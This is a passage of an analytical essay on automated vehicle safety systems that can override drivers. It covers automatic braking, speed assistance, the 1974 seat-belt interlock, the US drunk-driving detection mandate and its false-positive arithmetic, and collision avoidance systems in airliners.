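Chase found the delay "particularly confounding" because the Department of Transportation is also trying to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The current brake standard dates from 1995 and assumes a human driver. The agency took comments until 27 July, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA also withdrew an earlier plan for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles.

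Other changes follow the same logic. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) proposes exempting some automated vehicles from rules on defrosting and wiping the windscreen, which matter less when no human driver needs to see through it. According to Sidley, the agency has also begun granting American driverless-car companies exemptions from safety standards.

The brake pedal proposal would permit machines to drive but would not require anyone to let them. A passenger in a car with no pedal has even less control than a driver whose car brakes by itself, but nobody would have to build, buy or ride in one, and cars with human drivers would keep their pedals. It is therefore not an override mandate. FMVSS No. 127, on the other hand, will apply to nearly every new car, whether or not the buyer wants automatic braking. (Pedestrians and other drivers get no choice in either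 case.)

The two policies are also less contradictory than Chase suggested. A driverless-taxi company can put expensive sensors on a relatively small fleet and choose where it operates, while the braking rule has to work for the cheapest new car on any road. Both policies reduce the burden on manufacturers, consistent with what Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes as the administration's efforts to ease regulation. But unexpected braking is a risk in driverless cars too, and the passenger would have no pedal to override it.

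## European and Japanese rules that leave the driver the last word

The American braking rule bans an off switch but lets carmakers decide whether a driver can cancel the braking once it starts. Under European law, by contrast, a driver must be able to override automatic braking at any moment, and may be able to switch it off until the car next starts. Europe's rules on speed assistance give drivers even more freedom. Japan plans to require a device that overrides the driver's use of the accelerator in one narrow situation.

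### A treaty about drivers and animals

Most European countries belong to the *Convention on Road Traffic*, signed in Vienna in 1968 to make road rules similar across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must at all times "be able to control his vehicle or to guide his animals". Under Article 13, the driver must also be able to perform any manoeuvre the situation requires.

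It was unclear whether a car with automatic braking could comply. A driver who tries to accelerate out of danger while the computer brakes loses control of the car for a second or two, but a driver who hasn't noticed the danger is hardly in control either. In June 2013 the carmakers' international association proposed new wording to settle the question, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013).

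Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria then proposed an amendment to the Convention on Road Traffic (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 2016). The amendment accepts any driving system that meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, and any other system that the driver can override or switch off. It took effect on 23 March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*.

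Drivers' right to override the system therefore comes from UN technical regulations and EU law, not from the treaty. The amended treaty would allow a system that no driver could override if the UN adopted a technical regulation for it. The treaty is also not the reason for the American or Japanese rules, since neither country is on the list of parties printed with the amendment.

A later amendment, set out in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement for a driver, but only in countries whose own rules allow it.

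### Emergency braking that a driver can interrupt

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets out what automatic emergency braking (AEB) must do in cars and vans that have it, but leaves each country to decide whether to make it compulsory. The EU made it compulsory in *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which at first required AEB to detect vehicles and obstacles ahead, and later pedestrians and cyclists too.

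The UN wrote the regulation mainly for city driving. In the original version, AEB must work at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h (6 to 37 mph) for a car ahead and from 20 to 60 km/h for a pedestrian. On a dry road in good light, an unladen car travelling at up to 42 km/h must stop before hitting a stationary one. A car that starts braking from 60 km/h may hit the other car at 35 km/h, after braking has removed about two-thirds of its kinetic energy. The car must avoid a crossing pedestrian at speeds up to 30 km/h, but if it starts braking from 60 km/h, it may hit one at 45 km/h.

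These limits let the computer brake late. Suppose the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It has to start braking 8.5 metres from the target to stop from 42 km/h, and 11.5 metres away to slow from 60 km/h to 35 km/h before impact. In both cases, that is about 0.7 seconds before the car would have hit the target without braking. Swerving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds, so a car that does only what the regulation requires will start braking when the driver can no longer steer around the target.

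The driver must be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any deliberate action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency can do this. The regulation's examples are steering, using the indicator, and pressing the accelerator to the floor (kick-down). Each carmaker chooses which actions work in its cars and gives the list to the body that tests the cars.

Carmakers may also provide a switch that turns AEB off. Using it must take at least two deliberate actions, and it must not work above 10 km/h. AEB must come back on the next time the car starts. Turning off stability control can also disable AEB, and a UN proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would require at least two deliberate actions for that too.

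The American standard is much more demanding. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h) must avoid hitting it without any help from the driver, so it has to brake at least 1.4 seconds before impact, when the driver may still be able to steer clear. A guaranteed override would therefore be more useful under the American rule than under the UN rule, but only the UN rule requires one.

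The American ban on off switches looks wiser. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and reported that 34% switched off emergency braking at least some of the time. The survey does not show how often they did so, and some may have had a good reason, such as going through a car wash. But a driver who can cancel a false activation by steering or accelerating has little need to turn the system off for a whole journey.

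Under the UN regulation, false braking should not happen so often that it leads drivers to switch the system off, but the regulation sets no maximum rate. In January 2026, UN experts were due to discuss how to make AEB more reliable, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026).

### Speed assistance, from a chime to less engine power

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) works out the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. The EU has required it in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*. Carmakers can choose from four designs. The table shows the main terms from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021).

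| Design | What happens above the limit | When it starts | Longest it may last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed sound | A symbol flashes, then a sound plays | Sound after 3 to 6 seconds at a steady speed, sooner if the car is further over the limit | 5 seconds of sound |
| Delayed pedal signal | A symbol flashes, then the accelerator vibrates or pushes back | Same delay as the sound | 12 seconds of pedal signal |
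| Immediate pedal signal | The accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | The car reduces engine power to hold the limit | Within 1.5 seconds | No fixed time |

Only speed control takes over from the driver. The law permits this override but requires only a warning system, so a carmaker can comply with a sound and a flashing symbol.

The sound is easy to ignore. If a driver settles at 55 km/h where the limit is 50, the sound must start after five seconds and stop within another five, to avoid annoying the driver. By then the car has gone about 150 metres. The car must still display the limit, but it need not sound again until the driver slows below the limit and speeds up again, or enters a zone with a lower one.

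Speed control is more persistent. It must hold the car at a steady speed no more than 5 km/h below the limit, and in cars and vans it may brake as well as cut power. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder. Carmakers may not require drivers to floor the pedal, although drivers can choose that setting themselves. After an override, speed control stays suspended until, for example, the car drops back to the limit or the driver takes their foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds.

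Drivers can also switch the whole system off. Unlike the UN rule on AEB, the ISA rules set no minimum number of actions for this, but they require the system to come back on each time the car starts. If it stayed off, a driver annoyed by the sound on one trip could disable ISA for the life of the car, and the next owner might not know it was off.

### What Europe gave up

The transport researchers Oliver Carsten and Fergus Tate (2005), in *Intelligent speed adaptation*, forecast that fitting every vehicle in Britain with a system that only advised the driver of the speed limit would cut fatal accidents by 18%. A system that controlled the car's speed but let the driver opt out would cut them by 19%, and one that the driver could not override would cut them by 37%. For all accidents causing injury, the figures were 10%, 10% and 20%. A compulsory system that also lowered the limit in bad weather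 or heavy traffic would prevent 59% of fatal accidents.

In these forecasts, almost all the extra benefit comes from removing the driver's choice, and very little from controlling the car instead of warning the driver. This is plausible because people who want to speed are the most likely to opt out. But these are forecasts, and a system that drivers can briefly override by pressing the accelerator harder may do better than one they can leave switched off.

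In 2019, the European Parliament and Council ruled out compulsory speed control by requiring that intelligent speed assistance (ISA) let drivers exceed the speed limit. In 2021, the European Commission set the technical rules, which let carmakers use only a sound and a visual warning. When explaining those rules, the Commission described the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed".

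The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group that campaigns for road safety, opposed the second step in its response to the draft. It asked the Commission to drop the sound and the vibrating pedal, which it called neither appropriate nor effective, but the Commission kept both. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, ETSC described systems that cut engine power as the most effective and most appreciated. The Carsten and Tate forecasts support this only weakly, since they put control with an opt-out just one percentage point ahead of advice.

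ETSC (2026) later blamed industry pressure, claims that the technology was immature, and privacy rules for the shortcomings of several technical standards in the 2019 law. ETSC was a party to the dispute, and carmakers were probably not the only obstacle. In a study summarised in the Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025), University of Sheffield researchers interviewed people from several groups with a stake in the policy. The interviewees widely recognised that ISA could improve safety, but saw an override as a condition for making it compulsory.

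In Europe, lorries and vans over 3.5 tonnes must already have a speed limiter that drivers cannot override, which keeps them from exceeding 90 km/h (56 mph). The limit is the same on every road, so the device needs no camera or map and cannot misread a sign. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes, because heavy batteries push some of them over the threshold and the limiter makes them less attractive to buyers. ETSC objected that a heavy van is just as dangerous when it runs on electricity.

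### Misread signs and switched-off systems

To gain approval, an ISA system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and at least 80% on each of three types of road. The drive covers about 250 miles, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

Measuring by distance hides many mistakes. Suppose a 10-kilometre route has eight zones of 1.2 kilometres and two of 200 metres, each with a different limit from the one before. A car that gets only the two short zones wrong is right for 96% of the distance but gets one limit in five wrong. The short zones may also matter most, since they could be outside a school or in roadworks.

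Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars on real roads to measure how accurately their intelligent speed assist systems identified the speed limit (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*). The best car was right for 98.4% of the distance but at only 90.3% of the points where the limit changed. The worst, which Auto Express identified as the MG ZS, scored 91.3% and 74.3%. All three sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph.

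Three cars are too few to represent the market, and British roads may be harder for systems that carmakers had to prove on EU roads. The UK has not adopted the EU rules, although Which? reports that most cars sold there use software designed for both markets. But the worst of the three cars was wrong at about one speed-limit change in four, even though all three cleared the 90% mark for distance. The EU should add a test of accuracy at these changes, as Thatcham recommends.

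These errors are also the best argument for letting drivers override the system. If a car that could not exceed the displayed limit misread a motorway sign as 10 mph, the traffic behind it could be travelling 60 mph faster. The benefit that Carsten and Tate forecast for a compulsory system depends on the car detecting the correct limit almost all the time.

In the Which? survey, 46% of people with speed assistance switched it off at least some of the time, a higher share than for any of the other four features. Thatcham's engineers blame inaccuracy. But most people who turned it off told Which? they felt they didn't need it, so better sign recognition may not change their minds. The survey included cars from before the EU requirement and did not separate systems that only chime from those that cut power.

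The 2021 rules require carmakers to report data that could settle much of this. They must report how much of the time or distance their cars travel with ISA on and off, separately for each type of feedback, and how often drivers keep to the limit or override the system. From July 2024, national authorities had to send combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years. If drivers leave speed control on as often as the chime and exceed the limit less with it, regulators would have good reason to stop accepting the chime. The Commission plans to evaluate the 2019 law in 2027.

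### Japan and the wrong pedal

A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator will often press harder when the car doesn't slow down. Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. In the best-known case, an 87-year-old man in Tokyo's Ikebukuro district mistook the accelerator for the brake in April 2019 and killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter.

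UN Regulation No. 175, on "acceleration control for pedal error", took effect on 23 June 2025, according to the United Nations (2024). It covers systems that detect a nearby obstacle and limit the car's acceleration. In the test, the car stands still 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would without the system.

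For example, a car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would reach an obstacle 1.5 metres away at 10.8 km/h. To pass, the system would have to cut that speed to about 7.6 km/h. The standard is modest, but a car that keeps accelerating after a low-speed bump can go through a shop window or into a crowd.

Japan will require the system in new domestic models with automatic transmission from September 2028, and in imported models a year later. This mandate to override the driver is fairly easy to justify. Hardly anyone has a good reason to floor the accelerator when stopped a metre from a wall, so there is little doubt about what the driver wants.

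The same action is harder to interpret in a moving car. The Ikebukuro driver was travelling along a main road, so a system that only passed the test from a standstill might not have helped. Under the UN's emergency braking regulation, flooring the accelerator can count as evidence that the driver has seen the danger and wants to take over. A driver who presses the wrong pedal at 40 km/h with a van stopped ahead could therefore cancel the automatic braking by mistake. The regulation lets carmakers choose which actions count, so they could reduce this risk by accepting steering or the indicator but not the accelerator.

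## Devices that keep a person from driving

An interlock can block a command that the driver gave on purpose, whereas Japan's pedal-error device blocks one that the driver almost certainly gave by mistake. Congress has acted on two interlocks meant for every new American car. In 1974 it banned a seat-belt interlock, 14 months after the requirement took effect. In 2021 it ordered a detector that would keep drunk people from driving, but NHTSA has not yet proposed a rule.

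### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, only about a quarter of American drivers wore seat belts. From January 1972, NHTSA let carmakers install either protection that required no action by the occupant, mainly airbags, or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers could silence it by leaving the belt buckled behind them or knotting it so that it could not retract.

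When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required an interlock as a stopgap. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), from August 1973 a new car would start only if the driver was in the seat and the front belts were either latched or pulled out by more than four inches. People had to sit down before fastening the belt, so leaving it permanently buckled no longer worked.

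The interlock also prevented drivers from idling the engine without a belt. Bags of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, and in some cars the owner could disable the interlock by unplugging one connector. In April 1974, Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, answered a member of Congress on NHTSA's behalf about a constituent who had received a commercial offer for a device to defeat it.

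The seat belt interlock raised belt use. Observers in six urban areas found that 59% of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer. The 1974 cars were not supposed to start unless the belts were used, so the other 41% had evidently disabled or bypassed the interlock, or unbuckled after starting. An NHTSA survey of 19 cities found a similar gap, 67% against 28%, though belt use in the interlock cars fell over time as more owners disconnected the device.

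NHTSA had done very little testing beforehand. In the only study the Transportation Research Board could find, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with a buzzer, and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the buzzer was not statistically significant. People rarely tamper with a rental car, so the study greatly overstated how well the buzzer worked in cars that people owned. It did give some warning of this, since a third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

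The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw has said that members of Congress received more letters about the seat belt interlock than about President Nixon's firing of the Watergate prosecutor. Congress banned the interlock on 27 October 1974. Under the ban, as worded in the U.S. Code (2009), a safety standard could not require a belt interlock or let carmakers use one to comply, and no belt buzzer could sound for more than eight seconds. The law also let owners and dealers remove existing interlocks. Within weeks Senator Thomas Eagleton asked about Chrysler's complaint that NHTSA's rules made removal too complicated. NHTSA replied that it had no rules on disconnecting safety devices.

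Congress had a reasonable case against the interlock, because it was unreliable and owners were already disabling it. Its case against the buzzer was weaker, because a warning leaves the decision to the driver. The replacement, a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, barely increased seat belt use. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers buckled up with it and 12.8% without it.

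Seat belt use rose substantially only after states began fining people for not wearing one, and it had reached 75% by the time the Transportation Research Board wrote its report. In 2012 Congress relaxed its ban on seat belt interlocks. The current law, *Nonuse of safety belts* in the U.S. Code, lets carmakers use an interlock but still bars NHTSA from requiring one.

### What section 24220 orders

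Supporters named the drunk-driving law the HALT Act after the Abbas family of Northville, Michigan. A drunk driver going the wrong way on a Kentucky motorway killed them in 2019 as they drove home from holiday. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, pushed for the measure, according to Burke in *US House rejects effort to defund mandate on anti-drunken driving tech*. It became section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law.

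Far more deaths are at stake with these devices than with any other device on the road. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, reports that 12,429 people died in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the legal alcohol limit. That was about 30% of all road deaths. By comparison, NHTSA expects the automatic braking rule to prevent 362 deaths a year.

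Section 24220 directs the Secretary of Transportation to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. The technology may monitor driving for signs of impairment, detect whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above 0.08 grams per decilitre, or do both. It must work accurately and "passively", which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car, so a tube that the driver has to blow into would not qualify.

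If the technology detects a problem, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The law therefore allows either an interlock or a system that slows or stops a moving car.

The law does not provide for anyone to shut a car off remotely. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving points out that the law also does not authorise location tracking or give anyone, including police, access to a driver's data (MADD, 2026). But the section does not forbid carmakers to store or share what the sensors record, and it gives drivers no way to contest a reading. NHTSA or Congress could fill these gaps without abandoning the technology.

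### The detectors, and the missed deadline

The law gave the department until 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. In January 2024, NHTSA published an advance notice, the step before a proposal, asking for information. It received more than 3,000 distinct comments but missed the deadline. According to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the Secretary may extend the deadline by up to three years if no standard can yet meet the usual legal requirements, and must report to Congress at least once a year until there is a rule. The next report came 14 months later, in February 2026, and its section on the expected timetable contains no date. NHTSA still had not proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026).

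NHTSA and a carmakers' research group have been working on two alcohol sensors since 2008. One samples the air near the driver and compares its alcohol with its carbon dioxide, which indicates how much the cabin air has diluted the driver's breath. The other shines infrared light into a fingertip, perhaps on the start button, and estimates the alcohol in the tissue from the reflected light. Several states have tried a version of the breath sensor in government vehicles, but it requires the driver to breathe towards it. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit.

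Cameras are closer to the market, since many new cars already have one that watches for drowsy or distracted drivers. Drunkenness is harder to infer from eye movements, facial features or weaving within a lane. NHTSA said in its 2024 notice that distinguishing one kind of impairment from another was still a challenge. A camera that confuses tiredness with drunkenness might still correctly identify someone who should not drive, but it would not be detecting blood alcohol concentration, which the legal limit is based on.

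NHTSA also needs a test for these systems that gives every manufacturer a clear pass or fail. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, and is exploring an equivalent for touch sensors. No production car has either kind of sensor yet, so NHTSA cannot try these devices on one.

If a system detects that the driver is drunk before a trip begins, the car should stay parked. But a camera that looks for weaving can detect drunkenness only once the car is moving, and stopping the car in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent.

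### How often a good detector would be wrong

NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year in the United States and 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has a drunk driver.

A detector that is right 99.9% of the time, for drunk and sober drivers alike, would miss only 127,000 of the 127 million drunk trips. But it would also stop one in a thousand of the roughly 226.9 billion sober trips, or about 227 million. Only 36% of the drivers it stopped would be drunk. With roughly 240 million licensed drivers, it would wrongly stop the average driver about once a year.

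The table repeats this calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Detector is right | Sober trips stopped per year | Drunk trips missed per year | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 2.27 billion | 1.27 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 22.7 million | 12,700 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.27 million | 1,270 | 98% |

NHTSA's own trip numbers imply that a detector with 99.9% accuracy would make hundreds of millions of errors a year. The agency wrote that the number could be "millions to tens of millions", but that range fits an error rate 10 to 100 times lower. It knows of no technology that is claimed to come anywhere near 99.9% accuracy.

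The share of correct stops depends on how many drivers are drunk. If one driver in 50 is drunk late on a Saturday night, the 99.9% detector would stop 1,998 drunk drivers and 98 sober ones in every 100,000 trips, so 95% of its stops would be correct. If one in 10,000 is drunk on a weekday morning, about 9% would be correct. The count of drunk-driving episodes is also uncertain because it comes from what people admit in surveys. If the true number were five times as high, the overall share of correct stops would rise from 36% to about 74%.

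This calculation probably makes sensors that measure alcohol look worse than they are. It assumes that every sober driver is equally likely to set off the detector, but a sensor that is usually accurate to within 0.01 will seldom read 0.08 for someone who has drunk nothing. Most of its errors would involve people who had been drinking and were near the limit, and a wrongful stop at 0.07 is easier to defend than one at zero. The calculation fits cameras better, because tiredness, illness or disability can make a completely sober person look drunk.

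Requiring two positive results before blocking the car would also reduce false alarms. If the errors were independent, a 99.9% accurate detector would stop about 227,000 sober trips a year instead of 227 million. In practice, some errors would repeat. For example, a drunk passenger could contaminate both breath samples.

Wrongful stops might not even make the rule fail a cost-benefit test. MADD cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year. At $14.2 million each, 10,000 lives are worth $142 billion, or about $625 for every wrongful stop by the 99.9% detector. Most wrongful stops would probably cost less than that in lost time, though some would leave people stranded at night or unable to reach a hospital. (The estimate of lives saved is for a distant future in which nearly every car has the technology and it works.)

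The public seems much less likely to tolerate 620,000 wrongful stops a day. Auto Innovators (2024), the carmakers' association that later challenged the automatic braking rule, told NHTSA that people who never drive drunk make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate even an occasional false positive. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued that even 99.99% accuracy would be unacceptable and warned that drivers might try to disable the system. After 1974, that risk is hard to dismiss. But Consumer Reports (2024) thought the technology could greatly reduce drunk driving and perhaps eliminate it. All three could be right, because the benefits depend on a detector that does not yet exist.

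### The "kill switch" votes

Opponents call the technology a kill switch. Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, first tried to cut off its funding in November 2023 and lost by 201 votes to 229, with 19 Republicans voting against him, according to The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023).

He tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by a much wider margin, 164 to 268 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). This time 57 Republicans opposed him. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* says a 15-year campaign by MADD contributed to the margin, and reports that opponents raised concerns about privacy and due process.

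Some critics claimed that the law lets the government shut off people's cars, which its text does not support. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, said after the vote that the House had ensured "the government can shut off your car whenever it wants", IBTimes UK reported. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) likewise said that the law empowers the government to disable vehicles remotely. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both rejected this. The 2027 date is also wrong, because the law gives carmakers two to three years to comply after a final rule, and NHTSA did not issue one on time.

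The false claim distracted from a better objection, which is that a driver wrongly kept from driving is punished immediately, without any of the procedure that a police officer or a court would have to follow. The driver is stranded whether the federal government or a sensor in the dashboard made the decision.

In spring 2026 two Republicans proposed amendments to repeal the section outright. Roy (2026) submitted *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* in April. Burlison (2026) introduced *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* in May, but the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *BUILD America 250 Act Markup Amendments* lists it as withdrawn.

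Opponents had more success in the House Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills. On 3 June it voted 33 to 26 for an amendment by Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, that would prevent NHTSA from implementing section 24220 but keep money for research on driver safety, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development*. One of his two co-sponsors, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, is a Democrat. Under the amendment the Secretary "may study" the technology, and MADD complained that this replaced a required regulation with a possible study.

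The committee then approved the whole bill by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). It went on the House calendar on 5 June, according to Congress Docket's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026). The bill covers spending only until 30 September 2027, so the amendment would suspend work on the rule until then without repealing section 24220. NHTSA would then have about six weeks left to finish the rule, even with the longest extension the law allows.

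The remaining proposal is Scott Perry's No Kill Switches in Cars Act, which would repeal the requirement. NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026) dates the bill to February 2025, and Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, was promoting it again in July 2026. He cited privacy and cost, according to McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*

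### Alcohol interlocks and speed limiters for offenders

American courts and licensing agencies already use alcohol interlocks to keep many people with drink-driving convictions from driving drunk. The device would fail the "passive" test because the driver has to blow into it. If the reading is above a low limit, the car will not start. The driver must also give more samples during the trip. If the driver fails one, the interlock records the failure and may sound the horn, but it does not switch off the engine of a moving car.

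NHTSA calls these interlocks proven, and good evidence supports this. In a 1999 Maryland study, Kenneth Beck and colleagues randomly assigned 1,387 people with several alcohol offences to either an interlock programme or the usual treatment. The programme cut the risk of another alcohol-related traffic offence in the first year by about 65%. Random assignment matters because offenders who volunteer for an interlock may already be more determined to stop driving drunk. Reviews of other studies have found that most of the benefit disappears once the device is removed, so it seems to block drunk driving without changing the driver's habits much.

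Some states now have similar laws for speeding. Since July 2026, Virginia courts have been able to order speed limiters for drivers convicted of reckless driving. Washington state passed a law in 2025, which takes effect in 2029, for people who lose their licences over dangerous speeding. These devices use the car's location to find the speed limit, as some European speed assistance systems do, but the offender cannot switch them off from a menu.

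New York legislators proposed requiring a speed limiter for drivers whose cars get 16 speed or red-light camera tickets in a year. This would reach people whom the police never stop. The tickets are weaker proof than a conviction because a camera identifies the car and not the driver, but 16 of them are still strong evidence that someone regularly speeds in that car.

### Whether targeting explains the difference in support

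Requiring the devices only for drink-driving offenders makes a larger share of stops correct and is easier to defend politically. Suppose that without a device, people with drink-driving convictions would be drunk on one trip in 100. The same 99.9% detector that is right in 36% of its stops among all drivers would be right in 91% of its stops among them. Drivers without convictions are unaffected, and each offender has had a chance to contest the charge. Many offenders accept the device because they would otherwise lose their licence.

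Targeting cannot fully explain why people accept some devices and object to others. Electronic stability control is in every new car, and hardly anyone objected to it, because it helps drivers go where they are already steering. Most people also accept an interlock that makes them press the brake before shifting out of "park", because doing so is no trouble. Every day, the 1974 seat belt interlock stopped people who had done nothing wrong from doing something they wanted to do.

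In 2016, NHTSA and the federal trucking regulator proposed requiring speed limiters on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds, and considered maximum speeds of 60, 65 and 68 mph. The rule would have applied to a small group of professional drivers, most of whom had not been convicted of anything. The safety argument was that a truck at 75 mph has a third more energy than the same truck at 65. Many independent truckers objected that slower trucks would endanger the faster traffic around them. The agencies withdrew the proposal in July 2025.

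Proof of past wrongdoing therefore seems to matter more than the number of people affected. Relying on that proof is also the main weakness of devices for offenders. In federal records of fatal crashes, fewer than one in ten drivers over the alcohol limit typically have a recent drink-driving conviction. Even a perfect interlock in every convicted driver's car would not prevent most of these deaths, which is why MADD wants an alcohol detector in every car.

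## Aircraft: obeying the machine over the controller, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots train for years and take regular tests, so a rule that puts a computer's command above their judgement needs a different justification from an alcohol interlock. Since 2003, when an airliner's collision avoidance system commands a climb or a descent, the pilots have normally had to follow it, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. Aviation also has the best-known case of a machine that pilots needed to overrule and could not. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly pushed their noses down until they crashed, killing 346 people.

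### How two aircraft receive opposite commands

Most aircraft that fly near large airports carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals from ground radar. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) needs no equipment on the ground. It sends a signal about once a second, and transponders on nearby aircraft reply. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay before its reply, and how fast the two are closing from successive replies. The reply normally also contains the other aircraft's altitude.

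Like automatic braking in a car, TCAS divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time until they meet. It does a similar calculation for height. If both times are short enough, it first sounds a traffic alert, prompting the pilots to look for the other aircraft, and then commands a climb or a descent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the thresholds in its 2011 TCAS guide.

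| Height of the aircraft | Time left at the traffic alert | Time left at the command |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 feet above the ground | 20 seconds | No command |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above the ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

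The computer chooses a command by working out where a climb and a descent would each take the aircraft. It assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. It usually picks the direction that leaves more height between the two aircraft, but avoids making one cross the other's altitude if it can.

If both aircraft have the system, the first computer to choose a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction. If the first chooses a climb, for example, the other can only command a descent. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment, and then the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches.

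Pilots usually disconnect the autopilot and follow a TCAS command by hand, though on some newer Airbus models the autopilot can follow it. In most aircraft, TCAS is therefore a warning system that does not move the controls. But the rules now leave pilots so little choice that, in practice, they carry out the computer's decision.

### Cerritos and the American mandate

A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 started the search for a device to prevent such accidents. Early designs either did not work or would have sounded too many false alarms near busy airports. The FAA settled on TCAS in 1981.

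On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles, killing 67 people in the air and 15 on the ground. Congress responded in 1987 with a law requiring TCAS. The FAA's 1989 rule gave airlines until the end of 1991 to install it on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Congress later extended the deadline by two years.

This deadline slipped much less than the one for positive train control, probably because the equipment was further along. Piedmont Airlines had flown a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots, and an improved version for about 1,200 hours in 1987 with the pilots free to follow it.

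TCAS alone might not have prevented the Cerritos collision. The private plane's transponder did not report its height, and without that information TCAS can sound a traffic alert but cannot tell pilots to climb or descend. The mandate therefore depended on separate rules that required small aircraft near busy airports to report their height.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Russian Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Italy to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Both had working TCAS, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

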